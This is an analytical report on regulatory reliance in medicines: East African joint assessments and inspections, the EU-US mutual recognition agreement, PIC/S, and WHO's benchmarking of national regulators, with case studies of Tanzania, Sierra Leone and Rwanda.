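Early publicity for the East African scheme described a large gain in speed. Pink Sheet's *African Regulatory Harmonization Project Cuts Drug Approval Times And Saves Scarce Resources* (2017) reported that joint assessment had cut review times for a number of branded medicines from one or two years to a median of seven months. Three years later, in the summary of their article, Mashingia and colleagues, who included officials of the scheme and its funders, credited joint assessment with cutting the time from roughly 24 months to between 8 and 14.

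In the body of the same article, however, those figures are times for ordinary national assessments, in which one authority works alone. They fell from 24 months to 8–14 in Kenya, from 24 to 10–12 in Tanzania, and from 18 to 14–16 in Uganda. Past applicants had helped to estimate the starting figures. The article attributes the improvement partly to a common dossier format, which companies used for more than 3,500 national applications between 2015 and 2017. Only 49 applications went through joint assessment in that period. The common format may well have speeded up national reviews, but that is not evidence about joint ones. Ngum and colleagues nevertheless repeated the claim in 2022, presenting the improvement as a result for products that had used the joint process.

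Niyibizi and colleagues report that the median time for joint reviews fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023, while applications rose from 9 to 44 a year. The decline was not steady. Mashingia, Ngum and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory performance of the East African Community joint assessment procedure*, looked at 69 products that received a recommendation between 2018 and 2021. The median time was 933 days for those approved in 2018, 311 in 2019, 274 in 2020 and 606 in 2021, against a target of 465. They grouped products by year of approval, so a year looks slow if assessors cleared old files in it. Of the 19 products approved in 2018, 11 had arrived in the first five months of 2016. Companies caused much of the delay by answering questions late or leaving out test data, but Tanzania's staff were also slow to hand dossiers to assessors, and in 2020 the secretariat took a median of 140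 days to send the letter announcing the result.

The early claims also give little indication of how long the whole route takes, because a company cannot sell a medicine on a regional recommendation alone. Niyibizi and colleagues reported a median wait of seven months for national registration, against a target of three. Adding that to the 259 days gives about 15 months. This is a rough figure, since medians do not strictly add up, but it is longer than the 12 months that Kenya, mainland Tanzania and Zanzibar each reported for a normal national review in 2015–16. A company that wants to sell in only one country may therefore do better to apply there directly, though the joint route may still save time and a good deal of repeated work for a company that wants to sell in five.

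None of these studies compared similar products on the two routes. The 2023 study measured the joint procedure only against its own targets, so it does not prove that joint review is slower. But it leaves little evidence for the early claim that joint review halved approval times.

### What happened to fifteen recommended products

*Harmonization of medical products regulation* (Ndomondo-Sigonda, Miot and colleagues, 2021) gives a country-by-country count for fifteen early products in the joint procedure, taken from a 2018 report by the programme's steering committee. The table shows this count alongside two measures of national delay, from the 2020 and 2023 studies, and the number of reviewers that Ngum and colleagues recorded for each authority.

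| Authority | Registered, of 15 | Days from recommendation to registration, up to August 2019 | Median days, products recommended 2018–2021 | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania (mainland) | 15 | 60–90 | 515 | 50 |
| Kenya | 13 | 120–180 | 683 | 15 |
| Rwanda | 9 | 120–180 | 649 | 15 |
| Uganda | 7 | 120–180 | 582 | 30 |
| Burundi | 1 | 334–912 | 965 | 8 |
| Zanzibar | 1 | 60–90 | no figure | 10 |

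There were 46 registrations, out of the 90 there would have been if every authority had registered every product. This figure is misleadingly low because Zanzibar automatically recognises any product that mainland Tanzania has registered, so companies have little reason to apply there. Without Zanzibar, the figure is 45 out of 75.

The pattern continued after the first fifteen. By August 2019, only one product, the cancer drug cetuximab, had registrations from as many as five authorities. Between 2018 and 2021, Tanzania's authority granted 68 authorisations, more than any other.

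The two columns of waiting times are hard to reconcile with each other or with the seven-month median. Every authority with figures in both columns became several times slower, except Burundi's, which stayed very slow. Poor records may explain part of the discrepancy, since staff enter the dates by hand and only five of the seven authorities had complete data. The time companies took to file and pay cannot explain it, because both columns include that time.

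### Why recommendations stall

East African recommendations are not binding. The programme originally aimed for all the authorities to recognise one another's decisions, but by 2020 only Zanzibar had committed to this, and only for decisions made by mainland Tanzania. In 2018 the Community's health ministers agreed, in a non-binding agreement, that national decisions should follow from joint work. Some authorities still send each product to their own scientific committee before issuing a certificate.

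An authority that wants to rely on the joint review may also lack the report. One official told Ngum and colleagues that "only the list of products approved are shared without the report". Assessors often struggle to get the reports once a session has ended. Lack of trust is another obstacle. According to Mashingia and colleagues (2020), experienced authorities sometimes refuse to rely fully even on one another, and newer ones would often rather build their own skills than depend on a neighbour.

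Fees may deter applicants, but less than one might expect. Kenya charged $1,000 per application, Rwanda $1,250, and Tanzania and Uganda $2,000. Tanzania registered every product despite having one of the highest fees, while Burundi charged nothing and registered only one. Having to file and pay separately in each country probably deters applicants more than the amounts charged. Fees also make reform harder, because many of the authorities depend on them for income. Some officials doubted that a single regional agency could work, partly because nobody had settled how it would divide the fees.

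Burundi better fits an explanation based on law and staffing. It was still regulating medicines through a department of its health ministry, under a 1980 law, when most of its neighbours had separate agencies. It trained four pharmacists to assess products and lost all four to other jobs. But Uganda had twice as many reviewers as Rwanda and registered fewer of the fifteen products, so staff numbers cannot fully explain the differences either. In several countries, managers do not count joint reviews among assessors' normal duties, so the reviews have to wait.

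Companies may also never have applied in a small market such as Burundi. They have two years to file after a recommendation, and some file but then delay paying. Others avoid the joint procedure because it is stricter. National authorities had sometimes approved a generic without proof that the body absorbs it like the original, but the joint assessors required that proof. Officials told Ngum and colleagues that manufacturers take applications to the agencies that require less. This is some evidence that joint review raised the standard of assessment, though the higher standard helps patients only if products go through joint review.

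The count of fifteen does not separate products that a country rejected or left waiting from those that nobody submitted there. This is a serious gap because a binding rule would help only with the first group. Niyibizi and colleagues counted the explanations in their 19 documents. Shortages of staff, money or skill appeared in 12, slow national uptake in 8, and the lack of binding recognition in 7. These counts show how common each explanation was, not how many registrations each problem prevented.

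Good follow-through doesn't guarantee a useful set of medicines either, because a joint review can only process what companies submit. Tanzania registered all fifteen products, yet a 2023 study cited in the same review found that half of essential medicines were unregistered there, compared with 40% in Uganda and 28% in Kenya.

### Joint factory inspections

The East African authorities also inspect factories together against good manufacturing practice. *Performance analysis of EAC joint GMP inspections (2016–2022)* (Mashingia, Aineplan and colleagues, 2025) covers 37 factories in Africa, Asia and Europe. Inspectors visited 35 and assessed the other two from documents. Twenty-four factories received a three-year certificate and three failed. Most of the other ten cases were unresolved, often because the company had not submitted its plan for correcting faults. Two of these plans had been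 outstanding since 2016.

A typical team has two inspectors from experienced authorities and one from a newer authority. The visit takes about three days. Agreeing on a date took a median of 57 days in 2018 and 28 in 2022, against a target of 14. When the pandemic stopped travel, the region had no way to inspect remotely and extended some existing certificates by a year.

Joint inspection should spare a factory several separate visits, but the company still pays Uganda as the lead authority and the others at their own national rates. Under the published fee scales, an Indian factory seeking certification in all seven jurisdictions would owe roughly $40,000.

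The inspections also serve as training. The 2025 study describes them as a model for building skills elsewhere. It also recommends research into whether the newer inspectors have become more competent, which nobody had measured after nearly a decade.

### Skills, staff and donors

There is better evidence that the East African programme helped to build institutions. In 2012 Burundi, Rwanda and Zanzibar had only departments or boards inside their health ministries. By 2020 Rwanda and Zanzibar had partly independent agencies, and so did South Sudan, which joined the Community in 2016. The programme paired newer authorities with established ones, such as Rwanda's with Uganda's. Some authorities told Ngum and colleagues that they had never had assessors before joint reviews began. Burundi started registering medicines in 2016 and had approved 216 by the time of the 2020 article. Governments were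 also reforming their laws over the same years, with help from WHO, so these changes cannot all be attributed to the programme.

Donors including the Gates Foundation and the British government paid for much of this work. They gave almost $25 million between 2012 and 2017, of which $9 million went directly to East African activities. Member states were meant to pay a growing share, but little of that money arrived. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda did begin paying for their own staff to join inspections, and the heads of the agencies later promised to cover most meeting costs apart from flights.

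ZaZiBoNa has needed less money from the start. Member countries take turns hosting and paying for meetings, and companies' fees cover inspections. Sithole and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Zimbabwean authority that coordinates the scheme, expect these low costs to keep it going if donors leave. That hope is reasonable, but the World Bank was funding the wider regional project when they wrote, so the scheme had not yet had to run without donors.

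### The African Medicines Agency

The African Union wants to turn these regional projects into a permanent institution, and in 2019 it adopted a treaty for an African Medicines Agency. The treaty came into force on 5 November 2021, after the fifteenth ratification. In 2022, only two of the East African Community's members had ratified it. By December 2025, 31 of the Union's 55 members (56.4%) had approved it, according to Niyibizi and colleagues.

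The agency is taking over from the harmonization programme that the Union started in 2009. It can coordinate the regional schemes across the continent, and it has technical committees for factory inspection and for training. Regulators whom Ngum and colleagues interviewed expected it to review only complex products, such as biological medicines, and to leave other essential medicines to national and regional bodies. That would make sense for the smaller authorities. East Africa's joint reviews of biological medicines slowed sharply in 2021, partly because there were too few expert reviewers.

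In April 2026 Niyibizi and colleagues described the agency as being in its early operational stages and thought it too soon to expect data on its performance. The agency had a headquarters in Kigali and was recruiting staff, and the older programme was piloting a continental list of assessed medicines.

The agency complements national authorities rather than replacing them, so the last step of the East African procedure remains largely unchanged. A good continental assessment could still wait for a committee in one country and a fee payment in another. Ngum and colleagues recommend copying the European Union, where countries must accept medicines approved through the central procedure. African governments have not agreed to that, and Niyibizi and colleagues list sovereignty and differences between national laws among the agency's unresolved problems.

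## The agreement between the EU and the US to accept each other's factory inspections

Unlike the African governments, the European Union and the United States have a binding agreement, but it covers a narrower task, inspecting medicines factories for compliance with good manufacturing practice. Each side now normally relies on the other's inspection reports instead of sending its own inspectors. They signed the first version in 1998 but did not get it working for every EU country until July 2019. Both are rich and had long inspected factories to similar standards, so their experience suggests how much work mutual recognition takes when conditions are good.

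### Why the 1998 version stalled

The 1998 agreement was a trade deal with six annexes, which covered medicines, telecommunications equipment, recreational boats and other products. The medicines annex gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) three years from December 1998 to decide whether the inspection systems of the 15 countries then in the EU were equivalent to its own.

GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), from the audit office of the US Congress, describes the work about nine months in. FDA planned to compare laws and procedures on paper, then visit the countries that looked equivalent and watch their inspectors. It expected to spend about $10 million over four years, including 125 staff-years. It had not decided how to apply the annex's roughly 30 criteria, or which features of its own system another country would need to share. Its officials planned to do so during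 the first assessments.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2000) complained that the agreement's criteria were too vague to protect anyone. One criterion was whether an authority had the power to inspect factories. Public Citizen wanted to know how many factories the authority actually inspected, how long the visits lasted and what happened to companies that failed. It also objected that the committee making the final decisions would meet in private.

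The two sides never fully implemented the annex. Pharmaceutical Technology's *EU–US Mutual Recognition Agreement on GMP Inspections* (2017) blames disputes over companies' confidential information and, above all, FDA's doubts about whether every EU regulator was competent. Those doubts grew in 2004, when ten more countries, most of them formerly communist, joined the EU. But enlargement cannot have been the original cause, because the three-year transition period had already ended in 2001. According to *USA and EU adopt Mutual Recognition Agreement*, a trade news report, only some EU countries had systems comparable to FDA's, but the EU would only accept a deal that covered all its members, so FDA could not start with the countries it trusted.

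### How FDA judged 28 countries

Congress removed one obstacle in 2012 by allowing FDA to share trade secrets from inspection reports with foreign regulators without the company's consent. As FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) explains, FDA must first certify that the foreign government can keep the information secret and then get a written promise that it will.

In 2014 the EU invited FDA to observe the audits that European inspectorates carry out on one another. At the first one, English and Norwegian inspectors audited the Swedish agency while FDA watched. The amended medicines annex of 2017, published as USTR's *United States – European Union Amended Sectoral Annex* by the US trade negotiator's office, built a fixed procedure around these audits:

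1. European auditors examine a national authority and accompany its inspectors to a factory, and FDA may observe. The auditors score 78 indicators, most of which come from PIC/S, the international group of factory inspectorates.
2. The authority sends FDA the audit report, a conflict-of-interest questionnaire, four of its own inspection reports, the training records of the inspectors involved, its procedures and a list of its factories.
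3. FDA has the file translated and decides within 70 days whether the authority is "capable". There are seven criteria, including legal power to inspect, sufficient resources, trained inspectors and the means to protect the public from bad medicines.
4. If the answer is no, FDA must explain what the authority has to correct, and the EU can then ask for a reassessment.

A capable authority does not need procedures identical to FDA's. The EU's job was much smaller because it had only one agency to assess. It audited FDA, compared the two sets of legal requirements and finished in mid-2017.

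The new annex also dealt with the uneven quality of national regulators. It took effect on 1 November 2017, when FDA had recognised only eight countries, including France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. It would lapse on 15 July 2019 if FDA had not assessed all 28 EU members by then, provided they sent their files on time. FDA recognised the last one, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019.

Recognition could be partial. FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* shows that Malta's recognition excludes sterile medicines, among others. Slovakia's covers only plants that make a single, chemically synthesised active ingredient for medicines taken by mouth. The deadline probably made both sides more willing to accept such limited recognition. Recognised authorities must be audited every five to six years, and either side can suspend an authority's recognition but must give reasons.

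Veterinary medicines required another round of assessments, partly because many EU countries have a separate agency for them. The two sides added these medicines on 30 May 2023, when the FDA recognised 16 countries. The FDA completed the remaining assessments on 29 May 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

### What the agreement covers

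The agreement covers factory inspections, but neither side has to accept the other's approval of a medicine. Even for inspections, the annex defines accepting a report as relying on its "factual findings", so the FDA and a European authority can read the same report and take different action against the factory. This is closer to a binding form of reliance than to accepting the other side's decision.

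The agreement covers routine inspections of factories that make most human medicines already on sale, their active ingredients and most veterinary medicines. It excludes human and veterinary vaccines, medicines made from blood plasma, products for clinical trials, advanced treatments such as gene therapies, and blood, tissues and organs. The two sides were due to consider adding human vaccines and plasma products by July 2022. The FDA postponed this to July 2025, and in June 2026 the EMA still listed both as possible later additions.

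The EU and the US also largely do their own inspections before approving a medicine. FDA uses these inspections to check that the data in an application are genuine and that the factory can make the product as described. The annex lets either side ask the other to do a pre-approval inspection, but *Despite MRA*, another trade report, found that joint work on routinely relying on each other's pre-approval inspections was on hold by 2021 and had made little progress since.

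Either side may still inspect a factory in the other's territory, though this should be exceptional. The inspecting side must give written notice, and the local authority may join the visit. More often, a side can ask the local authority for an existing report, which should arrive within 30 days, or ask it to carry out a new inspection. Since July 2019, European importers have not had to retest each batch of human medicines made and tested in the United States.

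The annex also allows, but does not require, each side to use the other's inspections in third countries. This could be the most useful part of the agreement, because neither side can inspect all the Chinese and Indian factories that supply it. In *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020), a National Academies expert committee urged both sides to start at once. It saw no reason why an inspectorate that does good work at home should do worse abroad. The EU began only on 1 October 2025, after a pilot. Its national authorities decide case by case whether an FDA report lets them postpone an inspection of their own.

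### Inspections avoided

*Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (2019), by Abdoo, then an FDA associate commissioner, reports that by December 2019 FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. It also reports that EU authorities had done 29 inspections at FDA's request and FDA had done 14 at theirs. FDA cut its routine EU inspections by 25%, according to its annual report for 2019, quoted in *MRA: 25% less FDA Inspection in the EU*.

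Later figures combine all the countries that have such agreements with FDA, now including Switzerland and the United Kingdom. *Despite MRA* gives the numbers for 2022 and 2023, and The FDA Group, a consultancy, gives those for 2024.

| Financial year | FDA's own drug-quality inspections | Partners' inspections | Partners' inspections per 100 of FDA's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 548 | 144 | 26 |
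| 2023 | 776 | 187 | 24 |
| 2024 | 989 | 198 | 20 |

The partners' total reached a record in 2024, but FDA's own inspections grew faster as it recovered from the pandemic. The partners' contribution was therefore useful but shrinking relative to FDA's own.

FDA and the EU hoped to send the inspectors freed by the agreement to riskier factories. Pink Sheet's *Inspection Data Reveals US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement's Impact On China and India* reported a shift towards Asia even before July 2019, particularly among European inspectors. It is unknown whether medicines became safer as a result. The National Academies committee found very little data on the results of any such agreement, although some had been running for two decades. Abdoo agreed that FDA needed more data, but did not say how much the five years of audits cost, so that cost can't be weighed against the 157 deferred inspections.

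### The arithmetic of pairwise trust

If 30 national regulators want to accept one another's inspections, each must assess the other 29, which makes 30 × 29 = 870 assessments. A shared assessor that they all trust would need to do only 30. In general, n regulators without a shared assessor need n(n − 1) assessments, so doubling the size of the group roughly quadruples the work. The same arithmetic applies to governments that might accept one another's assessments of AI models.

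The FDA had two teams, and each could take up to 70 days to assess a country once the translation was ready. At that pace, a member would need 15 rounds, or nearly three years, to assess the other 29, not counting the audits that come first. If the assessments had to be renewed every five to six years, the group would have to do between 145 and 174 a year.

The EU and the United States needed only 29 assessments because the EU acted as one party. If each of the 28 EU countries had assessed FDA separately, there would have been 56. FDA's assessments drew on audits that the Europeans were already doing for their own purposes.

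Most pairs of regulators have never tried to agree to accept each other's inspections. The National Academies listed eleven mutual recognition agreements on medicines, seven of them with the EU. The nine parties involved, all rich, could have formed 36 pairs. Even signed agreements may not be working, and Pharmaceutical Technology counted only three of the EU's seven as fully operational in 2017. A country can also lose its coverage under an agreement. When the United Kingdom left the EU, it needed a new agreement with the United States, which took effect in January 2021.

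A shared assessor saves work only if every member trusts its results. It can also become a bottleneck or pass one mistake to everybody, as with WHO prequalification. But 870 assessments are far more than a group of small agencies could do, so they would have to share the work, whether through a common assessor, a regional bloc or WHO's own grading of national regulators.

### What a weak regulator can offer

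FDA spent years assessing European inspectorates because their reports could replace trips it would otherwise make. A country with few exporting factories can save FDA few trips. Inspection reports from India could replace many more, since India supplies much of the world's generic medicine, but FDA has repeatedly found quality problems at Indian plants. FDA often has the least confidence in local inspectors in the places where relying on them would save it the most work.

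The National Academies committee suggested that poorer regulators consider recognising trusted authorities' decisions unilaterally, as Mexico does. A regulator could start doing this quickly, but it may not see the evidence behind the decisions. FDA has traditionally blacked out so much of its reports that other regulators could not rely on them, and the committee expected only a few partners to receive full versions. A weak regulator may also struggle to show FDA that it can protect trade secrets. Unilateral recognition also doesn't help the country's own exporters, because foreign inspectors will keep coming to their factories.

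Small EU members probably did better than they could have alone. Malta and Slovakia were assessed because the EU insisted on including everyone, and FDA recognised each for the work it could do well. The same arrangement might suit a regional group elsewhere, such as the East African authorities that already inspect factories together. But the group would need something its larger partner wanted, and the EU could offer inspections of hundreds of factories and access to a very large market.

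### PIC/S

The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) places fewer obligations on its members than the EU-US agreement does. Members share inspection standards and training but have no duty to accept one another's reports. PIC/S (2026) describes the scheme as legally non-binding, unlike a 1970 treaty that provided for mutual recognition. DDReg Pharma's *Jordan PIC/S Membership 2026* counts 57 members as of January 2026. If each member had to assess all the others, that would take 3,192 assessments. PIC/S instead assesses each applicant once on behalf of all the members.

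Joining still takes years. Saudi Arabia's authority submitted its full application in February 2020, after a preliminary stage. A paper assessment came next, followed by a visit in March 2023. The authority became a member that July. The pandemic presumably caused some of the delay. China and Ghana have since applied for the preliminary stage, Ghana in February 2026.

*Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025) says that PIC/S membership gives "a degree of assurance" about an authority's inspections. However, a survey described in *PIC/S publishes Annual Report for 2022* found that some members do not trust other members' reports. The FDA is a member and used PIC/S indicators to assess the European authorities, but it still examined every country separately.

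Regulators use one another's factory certificates even without a treaty. Chong, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Progress of Regulatory Convergence and Cooperation*, surveyed the regulators of the 21 economies in APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. In 2020, 18 said they accepted foreign certificates to reduce their own inspections, although only 13 belonged to PIC/S. PIC/S probably did not create this practice, because 15 already accepted foreign certificates in 2008, when only four were members. The survey did not measure how often regulators skipped an inspection as a result.

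PIC/S may be more useful as a foundation for binding agreements. An arrangement in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, requires countries to accept certificates from any member's inspectorate that meets the PIC/S standard. An inspectorate that meets it therefore does not need to negotiate with each neighbour. Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam take part, so mutual recognition is not confined to rich countries.

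## WHO's grading of national medicines regulators as a way to build capacity

An authority needs to know whether a foreign regulator does good work before relying on it, and the EU and the United States spent years assessing each other. WHO assesses national regulators on behalf of all countries, using a scoring scheme called the Global Benchmarking Tool. It also uses the tool to build capacity, because each assessment ends with a plan to fix the weaknesses found. WHO began grading vaccine regulators in 1997, and in 2013 it started merging its separate schemes for vaccines, medicines and other products into the present tool.

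### What WHO scores

*The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool* (Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues, 2020) lists eight functions of a regulator: authorising products for sale, monitoring harm, policing bad products on the market, licensing businesses, inspecting them, testing samples, overseeing clinical trials and releasing vaccine batches. The tool also covers the national system behind these functions, including laws and governance.

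WHO divides this work into 268 sub-indicators. A fact sheet for each one gives the requirement, the maturity level it belongs to and the evidence that assessors should review. Clinical trials alone account for 30 of them, according to *Leveraging WHO's Global Benchmarking Tool to strengthen capacity in clinical trials oversight*. Assessors give each sub-indicator one of four ratings, from "not implemented" to "fully implemented", and the results place the regulator at one of four levels:

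1. Some elements of a regulatory system exist.
2. The system is still developing and performs essential functions only partially.
3. The system is stable, well-functioning and integrated. This is WHO's minimum target for most countries.
4. The system performs at an advanced level and keeps improving.

A country that asks WHO for an assessment first scores itself. An international team then checks those scores and carries out a formal evaluation. Team members may watch inspectors at work in a factory, or make field visits to see how the country collects reports of harm. Afterwards the regulator draws up an institutional development plan, which guides government spending and foreign help. In 2025 WHO helped 19 countries carry out their plans, for example by coaching factory inspectors in Tanzania and Ghana.

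Many governments take part because they want this help. Countries that make vaccines also have a commercial motive. *Worldwide Assessment of Low- and Middle-Income Countries' Regulatory Preparedness* explains that their vaccines are eligible for WHO prequalification only if the national regulator has reached level 3. A similar requirement kept the Bangladeshi cholera vaccine off WHO's list.

### How one requirement can hold a country back

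A regulator's overall level is the level of its weakest function. Suppose a regulator is at level 3 in everything except monitoring harm, where it fails one level 3 requirement, that companies have a legal duty to report serious side effects. That function is at level 2, so the regulator is too. Assessors would find no such duty in the country's laws and rate the sub-indicator "not implemented", and the development plan would call for an amendment. Once the law changed and the regulator put it into effect, the function would rise to level 3, and so would the regulator's overall level.

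Legal duties of this kind are often missing. *Pharmacovigilance systems in resource-limited settings* (2019) cites a study of 46 sub-Saharan African countries, only 13 of which required companies to report all serious adverse reactions.

Because WHO sets a regulator's overall level by its weakest function, good licensing work cannot make up for a poor laboratory. But the overall level misses some progress, since a country can improve in seven functions and stay at the same level. In 2025 WHO recorded an improvement in five countries, while only one, Ethiopia, newly reached level 3.

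### How many countries have reached level 3

Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues give a full breakdown of WHO's 194 member states for the end of 2019:

| Maturity level | Countries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 51% |
| 2 | 45 | 23% |
| 3 or 4 | 50 | 26% |

Only 26 countries had been through a formal assessment by then. WHO estimated the other countries' grades from older assessments or, for some rich countries, from their reputation as strict regulators.

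By December 2025 WHO counted 62 countries at level 3 or above. WHO had used the tool to place only 19 of them there. The others were on its list of advanced regulators or on a transitional version of that list. Two more countries reached level 3 in 2026. WHO (2026) announced Kazakhstan's promotion in April, and Mozambique followed in August, according to a WHO press release on WebWire, *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*. That would bring the number placed with the tool to 21 if no country has dropped out.

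The increase from 50 to 62 countries took six years, or two countries a year. At that rate, the other 132 would take 66 years. The two totals may use slightly different criteria, and the pace could change, but the remaining countries are likely to be harder cases. *Substandard and falsified medicines in Africa* reports that nearly 84% of Africa's regulators were below level 3 in October 2025.

### WHO-listed authorities

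Aid purchasers and WHO long used a different label, "stringent regulatory authority", to decide whose approvals to trust. The Global Fund first published a definition in 2008, based on membership of what is now the International Council for Harmonisation, in which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards. In 2017 WHO's experts limited the label to regulators that had joined before 23 October 2015, as a stopgap. A regulator outside the group could not earn the label by improving its work.

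The replacement designation is "WHO-listed authority". Under WHO's (2021) policy, which has since been revised, a regulator must reach level 3 overall and meet the relevant level 4 requirements for the work it wants listed. WHO then examines the regulator's performance over time, including what it produces and whether it follows international standards consistently. An advisory committee reviews the evaluation before WHO decides. A first listing lasts five years. WHO can remove a regulator from the list but must publish its reasons.

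A listing can be limited to certain products or functions, much as the FDA recognised Slovakia only for some types of factory. A listed regulator may use other authorities' work selectively, but it cannot qualify for a function if it leaves all the work of that function to others.

Other regulators can use a listed authority's assessments to shorten their own, UN agencies can use its approvals when they buy medicines, and WHO can use them in prequalification, but none of them is required to. The old label had similar uses but covered few regulators. *Scene Setting* (Sillo, 2024) lists only six whose approvals of high-risk diagnostic tests could qualify a product for a shorter WHO assessment: those of the EU, the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and Singapore.

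By the end of 2025 WHO had listed 41 authorities in 38 countries, including Indonesia's, which it added that year. Many others are on the transitional list, and Devex reported in 2022 that they had until 31 March 2027 to complete the performance evaluation. Tanzania is on the transitional list for medicines because it has reached level 3, so its place there does not show that it has passed the harder performance evaluation.

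WHO says that listing is not a capacity-building scheme. Listing could still encourage governments to invest in their regulators, because it partly addresses Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo's complaint that a better regulator brings a country's manufacturers little reward. How much it helps will depend on whether purchasers accept the newly listed regulators' approvals in practice.

### Tanzania

In December 2018 Tanzania became the first African country WHO confirmed at level 3. The assessment took less than a year. In the first half of 2018 WHO helped the mainland and Zanzibar authorities score themselves, carried out a formal evaluation and told them what to change. At the final assessment the mainland authority met all requirements for level 3. WHO did not score batch release, because the exercise covered only medicines and imported vaccines.

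Building the institution took much longer. Tanzania replaced its 1978 medicines law in 2003, about 15 years before it reached level 3, and amended the new law in 2004 and 2014. By 2010 its authority had an international certificate for quality management, which none of its East African neighbours had. It was therefore already well ahead of them when the regional harmonization programme began in 2012.

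Companies' fees paid for most of the authority's ordinary work. It received little or no government money at the start of the decade, and Owusu-Asante, Darko and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Performance of African National Medicines Regulatory Authorities*, put the government's share at 12%. But donors funded much of the regional training and joint work its staff took part in, so fees alone don't explain the authority's progress.

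It is harder to tell whether the authority's work improved along with its grade. Delays after joint East African reviews grew longer around this time, and Tanzania had a larger share of essential medicines unregistered than Kenya or Uganda, neither of which has reached level 3. But those delays are poorly recorded, and companies may not have applied to sell the unregistered medicines.

The 2010 survey of antimalarials in Tanzanian shops could serve as a baseline for tracking bad medicines. Repeating it with the same design would show whether customers are now less likely to buy a substandard tablet, though it would not prove that the regulator was responsible. Global estimates cannot replace a repeat survey. WHO estimated in 2018 that about one medicine in ten in poor countries was bad, and the figure was still one in ten in the 2025 annual report.

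### Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone's regulator is further down the scale. Its national drug-safety centre scored 79% in the 2019 evaluation, which used a separate scoring scheme with a pass mark of 60%. None of the health facilities or public health programmes examined passed, so looking only at the centre would have given too good an impression of the country's drug-safety monitoring. The centre had a clear mandate, but the Pharmacy Board, which runs it, had too little legal power to make companies monitor their products after approval.

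In 2025 Sierra Leone joined the WHO procedure for registering medicines that a listed authority has approved, which gives it a quicker way to use other regulators' work. This may bring medicines to patients sooner, but it will not train rural clinic staff to recognise harmful reactions.

Sierra Leone was not among the ten African countries at level 3 in August 2026, though it may still have made progress. WHO names the countries at the top two levels, most recently in its *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs)* (2026), but countries supply their detailed scores on the understanding that WHO will not share them in a form that identifies the country. Outsiders therefore cannot follow Sierra Leone's scores from year to year or compare them with its success at finding bad medicines. It is also unclear how much donors have paid towards its system.

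### Six East African regulators, before and after

Ndomondo-Sigonda and colleagues followed six East African authorities from 2010/11 to 2015/16, using 14 indicators and some questions borrowed from WHO's tool. Some of their figures date from after the survey period.

| What the authorities had | 2010/11 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| National medicines policy | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Regulations and guidelines | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
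| Their own factory inspections | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| ISO 9001 certificate for quality management | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Electronic information system | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Rwanda changed the most. It had no medicines law until 2013 and did not inspect factories until 2015, but it had reached level 3 by the end of 2025. A determined government can evidently reach that level in little more than a decade, which is less time than Tanzania took.

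Some of the other gains look weaker when examined closely. Burundi counts as having an electronic system, but the part for registering products did not work in 2015. The new quality certificates, in Kenya, Uganda and Zanzibar, all came after the survey period.

None of the 14 indicators measures staff numbers, so the survey cannot show whether the agencies grew. Much of the information came from the agencies' own managers, and some agencies provided incomplete information. Ndomondo-Sigonda and colleagues conclude that the regional programme contributed to the improvement, which is plausible, but they had no comparison with countries outside the programme.

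### Do the scores reward paperwork?

A regulator can write a procedure much faster than it can learn to follow one. Many of the tool's requirements concern laws, plans, guidelines and management systems, and a government that wants a higher grade may focus on these. WHO's policy gives this concern some support, because WHO also evaluates a regulator's performance before listing it, to get a fuller picture of how the system operates.

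The tool does have indicators for what regulators produce, though, and assessors can watch inspectors at work. Laws and procedures also matter, as the Pharmacy Board's lack of legal power shows. A regulator cannot reach level 3 by excelling at a few easy functions.

Regulators at level 3 can still have serious problems. Owusu-Asante and colleagues compared six African regulators at that level and concluded that they had too few staff to carry out their duties fully. Staff per million inhabitants ranged from 1.76 in Tanzania to 30 in Egypt. New applications waited about a year in South Africa before assessment began, compared with two to eight weeks in Tanzania. South Africa's grade covers only vaccines, so the delay does not directly contradict it, but a reader who saw only "level 3" would not expect such a long wait. Officials of all six agencies helped write the study, and they have an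 interest in asking for more staff but little reason to make their agencies look weak.

WHO also has a conflict of interest, because it helps regulators prepare for grading and then grades them. In 2026 it began sending its proposed gradings to a new group of independent experts, who advise on whether the findings support those gradings. The group should catch unjustified promotions, but it still bases its advice on WHO's evaluations.

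### Who pays after the donors leave?

Donors and WHO coordinate their help to regulators through a network called the Coalition of Interested Parties. According to WHO's report, the network has carried out 288 activities in 38 countries, with an investment of more than $125 million. Some of the resulting improvement could be lost if the funding ends, particularly where donors pay for travel, laboratory supplies or salaries.

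*Expanding global access to essential medicines* (Roth, Bempong and colleagues, 2018) recommends that outside money pay for systems, infrastructure and staff development, and that regulators find their own income for daily operations. Its main example is Zimbabwe's medicines regulator. A 1997 change in government policy let the regulator fund itself from the fees it collected. It hired a finance team, studied what it could charge without driving companies away, and took on new work gradually. It began regulating medical devices with condoms in 2005 and gloves in 2006, because HIV made those the priority.

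Zimbabwe's regulator is now at level 3 and is still funded entirely by fees. The government supplies 22% of the regulator's funds in both Ghana and Nigeria, and 70% in South Africa. These cases show that a level 3 regulator can cover its ordinary costs from domestic sources. But these are regulators that succeeded, and their markets attract enough companies to make fees worthwhile, which may not be true of a market as small as Burundi's.

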